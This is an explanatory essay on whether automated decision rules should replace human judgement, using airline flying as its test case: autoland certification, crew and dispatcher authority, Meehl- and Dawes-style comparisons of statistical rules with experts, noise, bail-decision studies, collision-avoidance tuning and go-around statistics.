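# Should automated decisions replace human judgement where many factors bear on one clear outcome? Aviation as the test case

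## The argument for taking people out of the decision

Automation is the transfer of a function from a person to a device that then performs it independently. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) human factors standard, uses roughly that definition. When the function is a decision, the device applies a decision rule, which is a fixed procedure that turns recorded data into a decision and leaves no room for discretion. The rule can be anything from a points score to a trained model. In human judgement, the older method, a person reaches the decision in their head by a process that nobody can fully write down. Psychologists have compared the two since the 1950s, and the rule has usually done at least as well as the expert.

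Some people conclude from that record that when many factors bear on a decision and everyone agrees on what counts as success, the machine should decide and no person should be able to interfere. Their usual example is airline flying, where instruments measure most of the factors (weight, wind, fuel, terrain, traffic) and everyone agrees that the plane should land safely.

The best argument for taking people out of the decision does not rest on human error as such. Human error is often said to play a part in 80 per cent of aviation accidents, but Kaliardos (2022), writing from within the FAA in *Enough Fluff*, calls it illogical to infer from this that automation would remove most of them. Automated systems bring failures of their own, people still make errors, but in new places, and the percentage leaves out every ordinary flight that a crew kept from becoming an accident.

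Jason Collins makes a better argument, based on direct comparison, in Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer*. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl collected twenty comparisons of statistical methods with clinicians, and the clinicians did better in only one. Meehl did think people could sometimes improve on a model. If a model gives a man a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, a person who knows that he is in hospital with a broken leg will make a better prediction. That suggests letting people override the machine's decision. Collins replies that people see such exceptions everywhere. Experts tend to improve when they receive an algorithm's output, but the algorithm alone is still more accurate, so he concludes that the best method is often to "fire the human".

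Peter Garrison applies this argument to airliners in FLying Magazine's *Pilotless*. He argues that flying is largely rule-based and that computers simulate aircraft well, so a program could practise for volcanic ash in the engines or a total loss of hydraulics thousands of times, with each run scored on its outcome. A human pilot might face either emergency once, if ever. Garrison acknowledges famous rescues, such as the 2009 ditching in the Hudson, but says that for every crew that saved a flight, one can find several that doomed one, a claim he supports with examples but no count.

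### Who decides what on an airliner today

Machines already do most of the handling. Before departure the pilots load the route, the weights and the forecast winds into the flight management computer, which works out a path with heights and speeds and then tracks the aircraft's position along it. The autopilot does the steering. FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter for pilots of smaller aircraft, explains that a basic autopilot controls pitch (nose up or down) and roll (the bank of the wings). It can hold a heading and an altitude that the pilot selects, or follow a programmed course using the navigation system. Either way, many times a second, it compares where the aircraft is with where it should be and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. On jets an autothrottle manages engine thrust in much the same way.

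Airline pilots therefore spend most of their time monitoring these systems and little of it flying by hand, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (Hampton, 2016), a report for the US transport department's inspector general. But the pilots choose the modes, enter the numbers, and decide whether to take off, which way to go round a storm, whether a warning light matters and when to divert. They also do work that has little to do with flying. Sami Makaleinen, a computer scientist quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?*, mentions directing the cabin crew's response to disruptive passengers and sorting out problems at the gate.

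People on the ground make some decisions. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, assign heights and headings, and clear flights to take off and land. For domestic airline flights in the United States, FAA's *§ 121.533 Responsibility for operational control* (2014) makes the captain and a dispatcher, who works in the airline's operations centre, jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a flight. The dispatcher then follows the flight's progress, and must cancel or replan it if either the dispatcher or the captain thinks it cannot continue safely. Once the aircraft is in the air, the captain has final authority. In a legal interpretation, the FAA (2010) held that a dispatcher may not declare an emergency against the captain's decision, and may act alone only when unable to reach the crew. The captain may depart from the prescribed procedures as far as safety requires.

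So machines handle the continuous control tasks, while people still make nearly all the decisions about whether a flight should start, continue or divert. The argument for taking people out applies most naturally to these decisions, because they require weighing many different factors, but there is almost no record of machines making them on airliners.

### How an aircraft lands itself

Automatic landing is the main exception. *Automatic Landings in Daily Operation*, Norden's article in Airbus's safety magazine, dates the first one with passengers to January 1969, at Paris-Orly.

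Guidance for an automatic landing usually comes from an instrument landing system, a pair of radio beams sent from the ground at the airport. One beam, the localiser, marks the runway's centre line and the other marks the angle of descent. Receivers on the aircraft measure how far it is from each, and the autopilot steers to bring both errors to zero. Close to the ground, the autopilot raises the nose to soften the touchdown and, if a crosswind has held the aircraft at an angle, turns it into line with the runway. Thrust is reduced to idle. After touchdown, the autopilot follows the localiser along the runway. Weight, balance, wind, altitude and runway slope all affect how the autopilot must be tuned, so the manufacturer has to fly a great many test approaches, according to Airbus' *Autoland Tests* (2023).

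How an automatic landing system handles a failed part matters more than how it steers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes two kinds of system in *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability* (2022), its certification rules for landing in very poor visibility. After a failure, a fail-passive system leaves the aircraft steady and on its path but does not finish the landing, so the pilot takes over. A fail-operational system can lose a component and still land. It may have three autopilots, for instance, so that two can still check each other if one fails. Each fail-operational aircraft has an alert height, at least 100 feet above the ground. If a required back-up fails above that height, the crew normally abandons the approach and climbs away, but if it fails below, the landing continues.

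Pilots on most approaches have a decision height, the point at which they must either see enough to land or climb away. EASA certifies landings with no decision height for fail-operational aircraft that can also steer, or guide the pilot, along the runway, so the pilot does not have to make that decision. Airbus training slides give the lowest visibility for such a landing as 75 metres, which an airliner at landing speed covers in about a second.

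In automatic landing, a rule has replaced a human decision under strict conditions. EASA requires automatic landing to be at least as safe as manual landing, and a manufacturer may not use the rarity of automatic landings to improve its safety figures. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) also requires the applicant to demonstrate accuracy across flap settings, landing weights, centres of gravity, winds, turbulence and variations in the radio signal, and to accept limits on use where the results show they are needed.

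The system works well inside those limits. Norden cites one European airline that logged 725 automatic landings over three years, of which five (one in 145) were unsuccessful, none with significant consequences. He also describes a landing in New York in a crosswind of about 22 knots, just under the permitted maximum of 23. The aircraft veered left after touchdown, and the crew applied full right rudder and disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft hit two runway edge lights during the swerve. At Singapore, something disturbed the localiser signal at 300 feet, a red warning came on, and the pilots landed by hand. Norden counts even a loss of redundancy at 500 feet among the five unsuccessful landings, so the figures don't show how often a landing would have ended badly with nobody on board to take over.

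### Advice, supervision and acting alone

"Automation" can mean a machine that gives advice, one that acts under supervision or one that acts alone. People who say that airliners "already fly themselves" usually shift from one of these meanings to another.

A flight director advises the pilot by calculating the same steering as the autopilot and displaying it as a cue, which the pilot follows by hand (Bombardier's regional jet manual, *Automatic Flight Control System*, 2003). The pilot is in the loop, meaning nothing happens until a person approves the decision or carries it out. With the autopilot engaged, the pilot is on the loop, meaning the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A person is out of the loop when the machine decides and acts and nobody can intervene in time.

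An airliner descends its last 100 feet in about ten seconds, so a pilot with a working disconnect button may have too little time to intervene, and be almost out of the loop despite being formally on it. A landing without a decision height still counts as supervised, because EASA requires that the aircraft be able to climb away at any point down to touchdown, and the New York crew took over on the runway.

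Engineers have often tried to put these arrangements on a single scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 scale has ten levels. The car industry's has six, from fully manual to fully automated, and the FAA has sketched three for future air taxis, with the human "within", "on" or "over" the loop. (A human "over" the loop watches passively and acts when the machine prompts them to.) Kaliardos objects that such scales describe whole vehicles, whereas people automate individual functions. Even a crude breakdown of driving gives him 24 functional states, which the car scale reduces to six levels. An airliner on approach may well be steering on autopilot while its pilots set the flaps by hand and receive collision alerts as advice. A proposal to remove the human therefore has to specify which decision it means.

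### The five premises

For any particular decision, the argument for removal can be written out like this:

1. A decision rule combines many factors more accurately than an expert does.
2. The outcome is clear, so a more accurate decision is a better one.
3. A person who can override a better machine makes the results worse.
4. The machine is better across the whole job, rare events included.
5. Its makers can show this before lives depend on it.

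People should therefore be taken out of the decision entirely, rather than kept on as supervisors who can override the system.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises hold. Without the first, there is no reason to prefer the machine. That premise has also been researched the longest, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *Human brain vs AI* gives the usual reason for it, which is that algorithms' judgements have less noise, the unwanted variation between judgements of the same case.

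The second premise connects accuracy with value. A more accurate forecast does not settle a decision when people disagree about what to aim for. A rule might forecast the fuel left on arrival to the nearest kilogram, and the airline would still have to decide how many late flights to accept for a bigger reserve.

The third premise does not follow from the first, because a less accurate person can still correct some of a more accurate machine's mistakes. Suppose a machine gets 10 decisions in 1,000 wrong and its supervisor, working alone, would get 50 wrong. If the supervisor overrides the machine eight times and is right in six of those cases, the errors fall from 10 to 6. If the supervisor overrides it forty times and is right in only the same six cases, the errors rise to 38. The result depends on how often people step in and whether they can pick out the cases in which the machine is wrong,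 which their accuracy when working alone does not measure.

The fourth premise is needed because an average over ordinary cases can hide the rare emergencies in which people die. Another example with invented figures covers twenty million flights. In routine flying, crews have two fatal accidents and the machine has one. But one flight in 100,000, or 200 in all, meets an emergency that no designer foresaw, and crews lose a tenth of these flights while the machine loses half. In total, crews have 22 accidents and the machine has 101, although the machine was twice as safe in routine flying. Other figures could reverse the result. Garrison's thousands of simulated emergencies are an attempt to supply the real figures, but they can include only emergencies that a person or program has devised.

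Finally, all of this could be true without anyone being able to know it. Regulators ask for an "equivalent level of safety", which means that whoever proposes a new way of operating must show that it is as safe as the one it replaces. If the only way to find out is to carry passengers without pilots for twenty years, a careful regulator has to refuse, even if the machine is in fact safer than a human pilot.

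When one premise fails, the argument usually still supports a more modest conclusion. If people override the machine well, they should keep supervising it and be able to step in. If the machine is better only at routine work, it should do only that. If the proof is missing, the machine can run in the background while its makers collect evidence.

### Who takes which side

Few people with a stake in airlines argue for removing every pilot now. Garrison expects it eventually, after military and cargo operators have done it. The manufacturers Airbus and Dassault asked for less when they approached EASA in 2017 about single-pilot flights, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. The nearer step is extended minimum crew operations, with two or more pilots on board but only one at the controls during cruise. Single-pilot operations, with one pilot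 for the whole flight, would come later. Supporters cite how little happens on long cruises, the shortage of pilots, and savings on wages and training. EASA found in 2025 that nobody could yet sufficiently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety even for extended minimum crew operations.

Pilots' unions want to keep two people at the controls. Ambrosi (2024), the author of *Fully autonomous planes could be coming to a flight near you*, is president of the Air Line Pilots Association, which represents more than 78,000 pilots. He mostly disputes the fourth premise, arguing that technology fails and citing a FedEx crew that avoided a Southwest jet in fog over Austin in 2023. The European Cockpit Association takes the same position. Both sides have money or jobs at stake, which is a reason to check their evidence rather than dismiss it.

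The remaining position is to divide the work decision by decision. Kaliardos wants planners to rely on tests of specific functions in specific conditions, and to distrust general claims about what automation can do. Collins, in *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it*, quotes a similar argument that people should stay in some loops for commonsense checks and leave others entirely. By that argument, an algorithm has to beat the available alternatives but need not be flawless. Collins himself forecasts in Behavioral Scientist that machines will replace people "decision by decision", so he and Kaliardos may disagree less about method than about how many decisions will pass the test. Airlines have already divided the work this way to some extent. In the 1950s a cockpit held a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, and airlines dropped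 the last three as equipment took over their jobs.

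## Why a rule combines many factors better than an expert

One of the earliest tests involved parole. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board to predict which prisoners would reoffend after release. He collected 21 factors, including age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job before, scored each one 0 or 1, and added up the points. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

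In 1928 Burgess compared his score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using data on 1,000 men who had appeared before the board. The psychiatrists could call a man likely to violate parole, unlikely to, or uncertain. The score, with a cut-off at ten favourable factors, gave a prediction for everyone. When the psychiatrists called a man unlikely to violate, one was right 85 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent, against 86 per cent for the score. When they called a man likely to violate, they were right 30 and 51 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent for the score. The score only matched the better psychiatrist for each kind of prediction, but a clerk could have worked it out from the prisoner's file in a few minutes.

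In the comparisons that Paul Meehl collected in 1954, the clinician and the rule had the same information and differed only in how they combined it. According to Robyn Dawes's 1979 review, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Meehl knew of only one study about ten years later in which the clinicians had done better, and another psychologist immediately disputed it.

The figures usually quoted now come from *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis (a pooling of earlier studies) published in 2000 by Grove, Zald and colleagues. It covers 136 predictions about human health and behaviour. In Recht's summary, the rule was clearly better, by roughly five percentage points or more, in 46 per cent of them, the expert was clearly better in under 6 per cent, and the two were within about five points of each other in 48 per cent. The rule's share of clear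 wins ranged from 33 to 47 per cent depending on how the researchers ran the analysis, so 46 per cent is near the top of the range. Recht also reports a 2006 meta-analysis of 48 predictions by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, in which the statistical method did better in 52 per cent and the clinician in 10 per cent.

The expert in these comparisons may have worked with colleagues. Grove and Meehl's definition of clinical judgement in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* can include a case conference, in which colleagues discuss a patient.

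In nearly half of the 136 comparisons, the rule and the expert performed about equally well. That is a good reason to use the rule where an expert's time is expensive, as in a hospital, but it is not a safety reason to take a pilot out of a cockpit.

### Equations copied from the experts

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, found that a good rule can be made without a long record of outcomes. He used ratings that 29 clinical psychologists had made of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, and rated the patient from least to most psychotic. Goldberg could check the ratings because all the patients already had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis.

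For each psychologist, Goldberg then fitted an equation that multiplied each of the 11 scores by a weight and added the results. He chose the weights to reproduce that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible, without using the diagnoses, so the equation was a simplified copy of the psychologist. Yet 86 per cent of the copies were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on. When he fitted the equations on only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the copies still did better in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

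His explanation is that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired, bored or ill will rate the same profile differently from one day to the next, while the equation applies the psychologist's usual policy every time. Copying also has a cost, because a psychologist may notice a meaningful pattern among the scores that no weighted sum can express. Goldberg gives a formula for the net gain in accuracy:

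gain = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Each letter stands for a correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Rₑ measures how closely the best weighted sum of the scores follows the diagnoses, and Rₛ measures how closely a weighted sum of the scores follows the psychologist's ratings. G is the correlation between those two sums. C is the correlation between the parts of the diagnoses and the ratings that the sums don't explain, so it captures any valid insight the psychologist has beyond a weighted sum.

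For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. At these values, the copy's consistency raises the correlation with the diagnoses by about 0.07, and the loss of the psychologist's insight lowers it by about 0.05. The psychologists saw something that their equations missed, but their inconsistency slightly outweighed it. The correlation rose only a little, from 0.28 for the typical psychologist to 0.31 for the typical copy.

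A cruder formula, which added three of the questionnaire scores and subtracted two others, did much better than either. It reached 0.44, while the best of the 29 psychologists reached 0.39. Meehl had chosen this task because psychologists believed the profiles had to be read as whole patterns, in which case simple addition should have done badly.

### Why rough weights are good enough

Dawes and his colleague Corrigan then asked whether the experts' weights mattered at all. They put every factor on a common scale and decided whether it counted for or against the outcome. Then they drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times for each task. They also tried equal weights. The table shows the average correlation between prediction and outcome in five tasks.

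| Task | Human judges | Equations copied from the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
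| Artificial values given to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Equal weights did better than the average judge every time. The judges' figure of 0.19 for the Oregon admissions committee is shaky because it rests on only 23 students. The ellipses are the most surprising case. The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its features in pairs, so a sum was the wrong kind of formula, but it still came very close.

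Rough weights work because totals built from the same factors tend to be correlated even when the weights differ. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.8. Fitted weights can even do worse than equal ones when there are few cases, because they reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes recommends having at least 15 or 20 cases per factor before trusting fitted weights.

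People still have to choose the factors. Dawes describes a 1972 study by Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors coded specific features of each biopsy and then rated its overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but an equation using the features they had coded did predict survival. The doctors had picked out useful signs but combined them badly. In an aircraft without pilots, engineers would similarly choose what the sensors measure, and a rule would combine the measurements.

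Dawes knew of one published exception to the success of copied equations. Libby, in 1976, asked 43 bank loan officers to say which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74 per cent of the firms, and the equations copied from them about 72 per cent. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some lopsided financial ratios, and found that 72 per cent of the copies were now more accurate than the officers. If a change of scale can reverse a result, small differences in this literature don't prove much in either direction. (The plain ratio of assets to liabilities got 80 per cent of the firms right.)

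These simple sums also work only if a higher value of a factor always points the same way, whatever the other factors are. Better exam results, for example, never count against an applicant. Flying often breaks this condition. Extra height helps a crew whose engines have failed but is a problem for a crew about to land, and airspeed can be dangerously high or dangerously low. An engineer can deal with airspeed by measuring its distance from a target, and a model trained on enough data can learn how factors interact. So some rule may well suit flying, but the success of simple sums with students' grades is weak evidence of that.

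### What noise costs

Inconsistency of the kind Goldberg found is one form of noise, a term Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein popularised in 2021. Courts show two forms of it. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan says that in criminal justice, different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and a single judge treats cases differently from day to day.

Bias is different: it is the average error, the amount by which judgements are too high or too low overall. If noise means the standard deviation of the judgements around their own average, the two combine in a simple way:

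average squared error = bias² + noise²

Each error is the bias plus a random deviation. Squaring that sum produces a cross-term, which disappears on averaging because the deviations cancel out.

Suppose many experts estimate how late a particular flight will be. Their estimates are 3 minutes too high on average (bias) and have a standard deviation of 8 minutes (noise), so their average squared error is 9 + 64 = 73. A rule that is 5 minutes too high every time has a squared error of 25, because it has no noise. The rule is more accurate overall, although a comparison of bias alone would favour the experts.

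Noise makes probability forecasts less accurate in the same way. A forecast can be scored by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If 70 per cent of people in a group have the outcome, a forecaster who always says 0.7 has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A forecaster who says 0.5 or 0.9 at random, equally often, has an average squared error of 0.25, although the average forecast is still 0.7.

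The forecaster's wavering increases the error only because it is random. If the forecaster instead said 0.9 for one half of the group and 0.5 for the other, and those were the true rates, the error would fall to 0.17. An expert whose opinion varies from case to case may be noisy or may be picking up real differences, and the only way to tell is to compare the opinions with the outcomes.

Kahneman (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, attributes most human error to noise. He cites the finding that equations copied from clinicians are more accurate than the clinicians, and says that algorithms should replace people whenever possible. Dawes's table suggests that noise is only part of the explanation. A copied equation has no noise, so the copies should have done better than random weights if the judges had weighted the factors sensibly. In three of the five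 tasks the copies did worse than random weights, slightly in one and clearly in the other two. Those judges were using poor weights and applying them inconsistently.

Averaging several experts' judgements also reduces noise, without replacing people. If four experts estimate the flight's delay independently, averaging their estimates cuts the squared noise from 64 to 16. The total error is then 9 + 16 = 25, the same as the rule's, and a fifth expert would make the group more accurate than the rule. In Goldberg's data, the pooled rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical copied equation, and copying the pooled rating did not improve it. But pooling is slow and expensive. An airliner carries only two pilots, and many of their decisions leave no time to collect independent opinions.

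Where an algorithm cannot take over, Kahneman recommends imposing process and discipline on people's judgements so that they behave more like algorithms. Airlines have long done this with checklists, which fix the order of a pilot's actions, and decision heights, at which every crew applies the same test of whether to land. The judgements of pilots who follow such procedures probably vary less than those of psychologists reading personality profiles. If so, a machine's consistency would be less of an advantage in a cockpit than it was in a clinic.

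### Why scoring by averages favours the rule

Recht thinks the rule's long record of beating experts follows almost automatically from how researchers score predictions. His argument uses standard decision theory. Suppose each of N people either has an outcome (y = 1) or does not (y = 0). A forecaster sees recorded data x about each person and makes a prediction p. A scoring function S(p, y) measures how bad each prediction was, and the forecaster's result is the average of S over all N people.

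Two people with identical data should get the same prediction, since nothing in the record tells them apart. So Recht sorts the people into groups with the same x. If a fraction q of a group has the outcome, the group's average score is

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

The best prediction for the group is the value of p that makes this smallest. It depends only on q and the scoring function, so nobody needs to understand the individuals to find it.

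With squared error as the score, the expression becomes q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Nobody working from the same data can remove the first term. The second term is the penalty for predicting anything other than the group's actual rate, so it is zero when p = q. In the group with a 70 per cent rate, the first term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the wavering forecaster's penalty is 0.2² = 0.04 for each prediction. These add up to the 0.25 found earlier.

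An expert who used the recorded data perfectly would also predict q every time and so tie with the best rule. Once people agree to judge predictions by their average score, the scoring method determines the best way to predict, which Recht calls metrical determinism.

The derivation shows that some rule is at least as good as any expert with the same data, but not that anyone has found that rule, because q is known only after the outcomes are in. The makers of a rule have to estimate q from past cases, which may be too few, have gaps in their records, or include factors that carry no information. The estimates also go out of date. Technology companies retrain their prediction systems constantly for this reason, while medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades, according to Recht, even though they lose their value within years. If the future is completely unlike the past, neither the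 rule nor the expert can predict it.

The list of possible outcomes also has to be short. Meehl thought statistics could settle multiple-choice questions, such as whether a prisoner will violate parole, but that open-ended questions needed a clinician. Recht says many readers missed this distinction and thought Meehl was arguing for doing away with clinicians.

Experts complain most about the condition that both sides have the same data, because in ordinary work they see more than the file contains. A doctor, for example, notices how a patient walks into the room. Meehl answered that such observations should be tested in the same way as any others. Someone can record how often a clinician is right when claiming that a case is different. If the table of past rates is still more accurate in those cases, the clinician's feeling deserves no weight. That test is fair, but studies that give both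 sides only the file don't include it.

Research on simple heuristics seems to show that people judge well when problems reach them in a familiar form. The statistician Cosma Shalizi contrasts this work with Meehl's results in his notebook page *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004). He considers whether the clinical experiments were too artificial. He also suggests that clinicians may do about as well as a human brain can with limited time and information, in which case a computer without those limits could still do better. He says he cannot judge between the explanations he offers.

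### Bail decisions and the outcomes nobody sees

Most of these comparisons assume that researchers know what happened to everyone, but the expert's decision often determines whether they can observe the outcome. Bail is the clearest example. American judges decide millions of times a year whether to jail a defendant or release them until trial. The decision depends on a forecast of what the defendant would do if released, so it seems ideal for a trained model. Mullainathan cites a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues as finding that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones, and that these mistakes could have been better identified in advance.

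A claim like that is hard to prove. If a judge jails a man and the model would have released him, nobody can observe whether he would have come back for his trial. Researchers could assume he would have behaved like released defendants with matching records. But the judge may have jailed him because of something not in the record, such as his behaviour in court, and then the assumption makes the model look better than it is. Burgess faced a similar difficulty, because only prisoners who had been granted parole could violate it.

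Researchers can get round part of this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. Suppose cases are assigned at random, so that two judges see similar defendants, and out of every 100 the lenient judge releases 90 and the strict one 80. Researchers can use the model to pick out the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and treat them as jailed. They know how the other 80 behaved, so they can compare them with the strict judge's 80 without guessing what jailed defendants would have done. If fewer of the model's 80 failed to appear, the model chose better than the strict judge did.

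This method supports only some of the claims people make for such models. It can show that a model would make better choices about which additional defendants to jail. It provides no evidence on how the defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed would behave if released, so it cannot show that releasing them would be safe. It also measures only the outcome the model predicts, and a judge may care about other things.

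### From single forecasts to a flight

For most forecasts in this research, someone reads a fixed set of facts, gives one answer and moves on to the next case. On a flight, each action changes the situation in which the crew must choose the next one.

A crew approaching a line of thunderstorms can go round to the left or the right, turn back, or continue for ten minutes to see whether a gap opens. Continuing uses fuel but gives them more information. Meehl asked whether an expert or a rule predicts better from a fixed set of data, which leaves out the option of gathering more. The value of each choice depends on what the crew will still be able to do afterwards, so a rule for this decision has to compare whole plans, including plans to wait and find out more.

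Mistakes also accumulate over a flight. If a rule makes 100 decisions on each flight and gets each one right 99.9 per cent of the time, nearly 10 per cent of flights will contain at least one error, assuming that errors are independent and cannot be corrected. If the rule catches and repairs 99 errors out of 100, the share of flights with an uncorrected error falls to about 0.1 per cent. A rule that made ten times as many errors but left only one in 1,000 uncorrected would do equally well. The studies since Burgess have measured the accuracy of single decisions, which is therefore not enough to tell which of two ways of flying is safer. An early error by the rule may also take the aircraft into a situation that the records hardly cover, where the rule can no longer rely on the future resembling the past.

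Flight records, like bail records, don't show what would have happened if the other choice had been made. When a crew diverts because of fog, nobody finds out whether they could have landed. An airline can look at crews who continued in similar fog, but those crews may have continued because they could see that it was thinner. Researchers can test both choices in a simulator, which is the appeal of Garrison's simulated emergencies, but the results depend on how accurately the simulator reproduces fog.

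Machines can be very good at sequences of actions in which each action changes the situation for the next. The board game Go is one such sequence, and Kahneman recalls that people expected AI to take ten years to master it, when it took far less. But a program can practise Go under exactly the rules of a real game, and no simulator reproduces an airliner's surroundings that faithfully. Automatic landing is also such a sequence, but its success owes little to the kind of evidence Meehl collected. Engineers based the steering on the physics of the aircraft and then tested it, without counting how often past landings in each group of similar cases had gone well.

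The research on experts and rules applies more directly to the forecasts that crews and dispatchers make during a flight, such as whether fog at the destination will have lifted by arrival or whether the aircraft will land with its fuel reserve intact. These questions come up every day, have only a few possible answers, and have outcomes that an airline can record. It is therefore sensible to start by assuming that a well-maintained rule will be at least as accurate as an experienced pilot with the same information. The decision to divert uses those forecasts but also depends on what the crew can do next and how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a small risk.

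## What makes an outcome clear

Nearly all of an airline crew's options end in a safe landing, and they differ mainly in cost, delay, comfort and very small risks. Everyone on board wants to avoid a crash, as people who defend the second premise usually point out, but this settles few of the crew's decisions.

"Clear" can mean at least five things, and each is a separate question to ask about a decision:

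1. Do all the people affected agree on what success is?
2. Can anyone measure it?
3. Does the result show soon?
4. Can anyone trace the result to the decision, and rule out luck or somebody else's actions?
5. Is there a single goal, or are there several to trade off?

Engineers need agreement on the goal, and on how to weigh competing goals, before they can define what a rule should achieve. To test the rule, they need results that are measurable, prompt and traceable. The table applies the five questions to four decisions in flying.

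| | Avoiding a collision | Abandoning an unstable approach | Diverting for a sick passenger | Trading fuel and delay against safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed? | Yes | Yes | Only in obvious emergencies | No |
| Measurable? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Fuel and delay yes, margin barely |
| Soon? | Within a minute or so | Within minutes | Often only after the passenger has left the aircraft | Fuel and delay the same day, lost safety almost never |
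| Traceable? | Largely, by simulation | Seldom, because most unstable approaches end safely | Seldom | Fuel and delay largely, safety seldom |
| One goal? | Two: few collisions and few needless warnings | Mostly one, but both choices carry risk | Several | Several |

### Avoiding a collision

Large airliners carry a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if there is a risk of collision. The established system is TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the US standards body RTCA accepted a successor, ACAS X, in September 2018.

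Few decisions in flying have a clearer outcome than how to avoid another aircraft. Everyone in both aircraft wants to avoid a collision and learns almost at once whether they have. Engineers can also replay the encounter in a simulator with and without the collision warning. Their main measure of safety is the probability of a near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

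A second goal is for the system to stay silent when nothing is wrong, because warnings distract pilots. Developers therefore also count warnings, including those given to aircraft flying level and 500 feet apart in height.

Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) explain in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that sensors are noisy and pilots vary in how they respond, so the designers of ACAS X had to work with probabilities. The designers scored each possible result. According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), a near collision has a large negative score and a warning has a small negative one, and the system picks the action with the best expected score.

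Suppose a near collision scores −1,000 and a warning scores −1. If we consider only the next step, a warning is worth giving when it cuts the chance of a near collision by more than one in 1,000. If the engineers change the warning's score to −5, it must cut that chance by more than five in 1,000. Pilots then get fewer needless warnings but run a slightly greater risk of a near collision.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) stresses that engineers must tune these penalties carefully to balance safety against efficient operation. A better design can improve both, as ACAS X has a lower collision risk than TCAS and gives fewer warnings. Past some point, though, reducing warnings further raises the risk, and a person has to decide how large the penalties should be.

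### Why rules aim at substitutes

Everyone agrees that an aircraft should not crash, and a crash is easy to recognise. But crashes are so rare that they give almost no feedback on everyday decisions. Suppose one flight in five million ends in a fatal crash and a pilot makes 10,000 flights in a career. Only two pilots in 1,000 would have such a crash. An airline with 500,000 flights a year would have a 90 per cent chance of a year without one. A rival of the same size with twice the risk would have an 82 per cent chance, so both would probably finish the year without a fatal crash.

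Airlines therefore judge approaches by whether they are stable, which can be observed on every flight. By a set height, the aircraft should be on the right path, close to its target speed and ready for landing. If it isn't, airline policy normally requires the crew to go around (abandon the landing and climb away).

Crews seldom go around from an unstable approach. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) estimates that about 4 per cent of approaches are unstable and that only about 3 per cent of those lead to a go-around. Out of 100,000 approaches, about 4,000 would be unstable, and crews would land from about 3,880 of them.

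*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) calls this arguably the greatest threat to flight safety today. It cites a study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which aircraft run off the side or end of the runway. A decision to go around could have prevented 83 per cent of them. About 65 per cent of all accidents happen during approach and landing, and the report takes 83 per cent of that share to conclude that going around could prevent 54 per cent of all accidents. That estimate is too high, because it treats every approach and landing accident as if it were a runway excursion. It also relies on hindsight, since not landing always prevents a runway excursion.

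A stable approach is a useful but incomplete proxy for safety. In just over half of the landing excursions, the approach was fully stable and things went wrong only during the landing, so a rule based only on stability would miss these cases. The rest followed unstable approaches, which were a small minority of all approaches. If the two sets of figures are comparable, landing from an unstable approach is more than twenty times as likely to end in an excursion as landing from a stable one.

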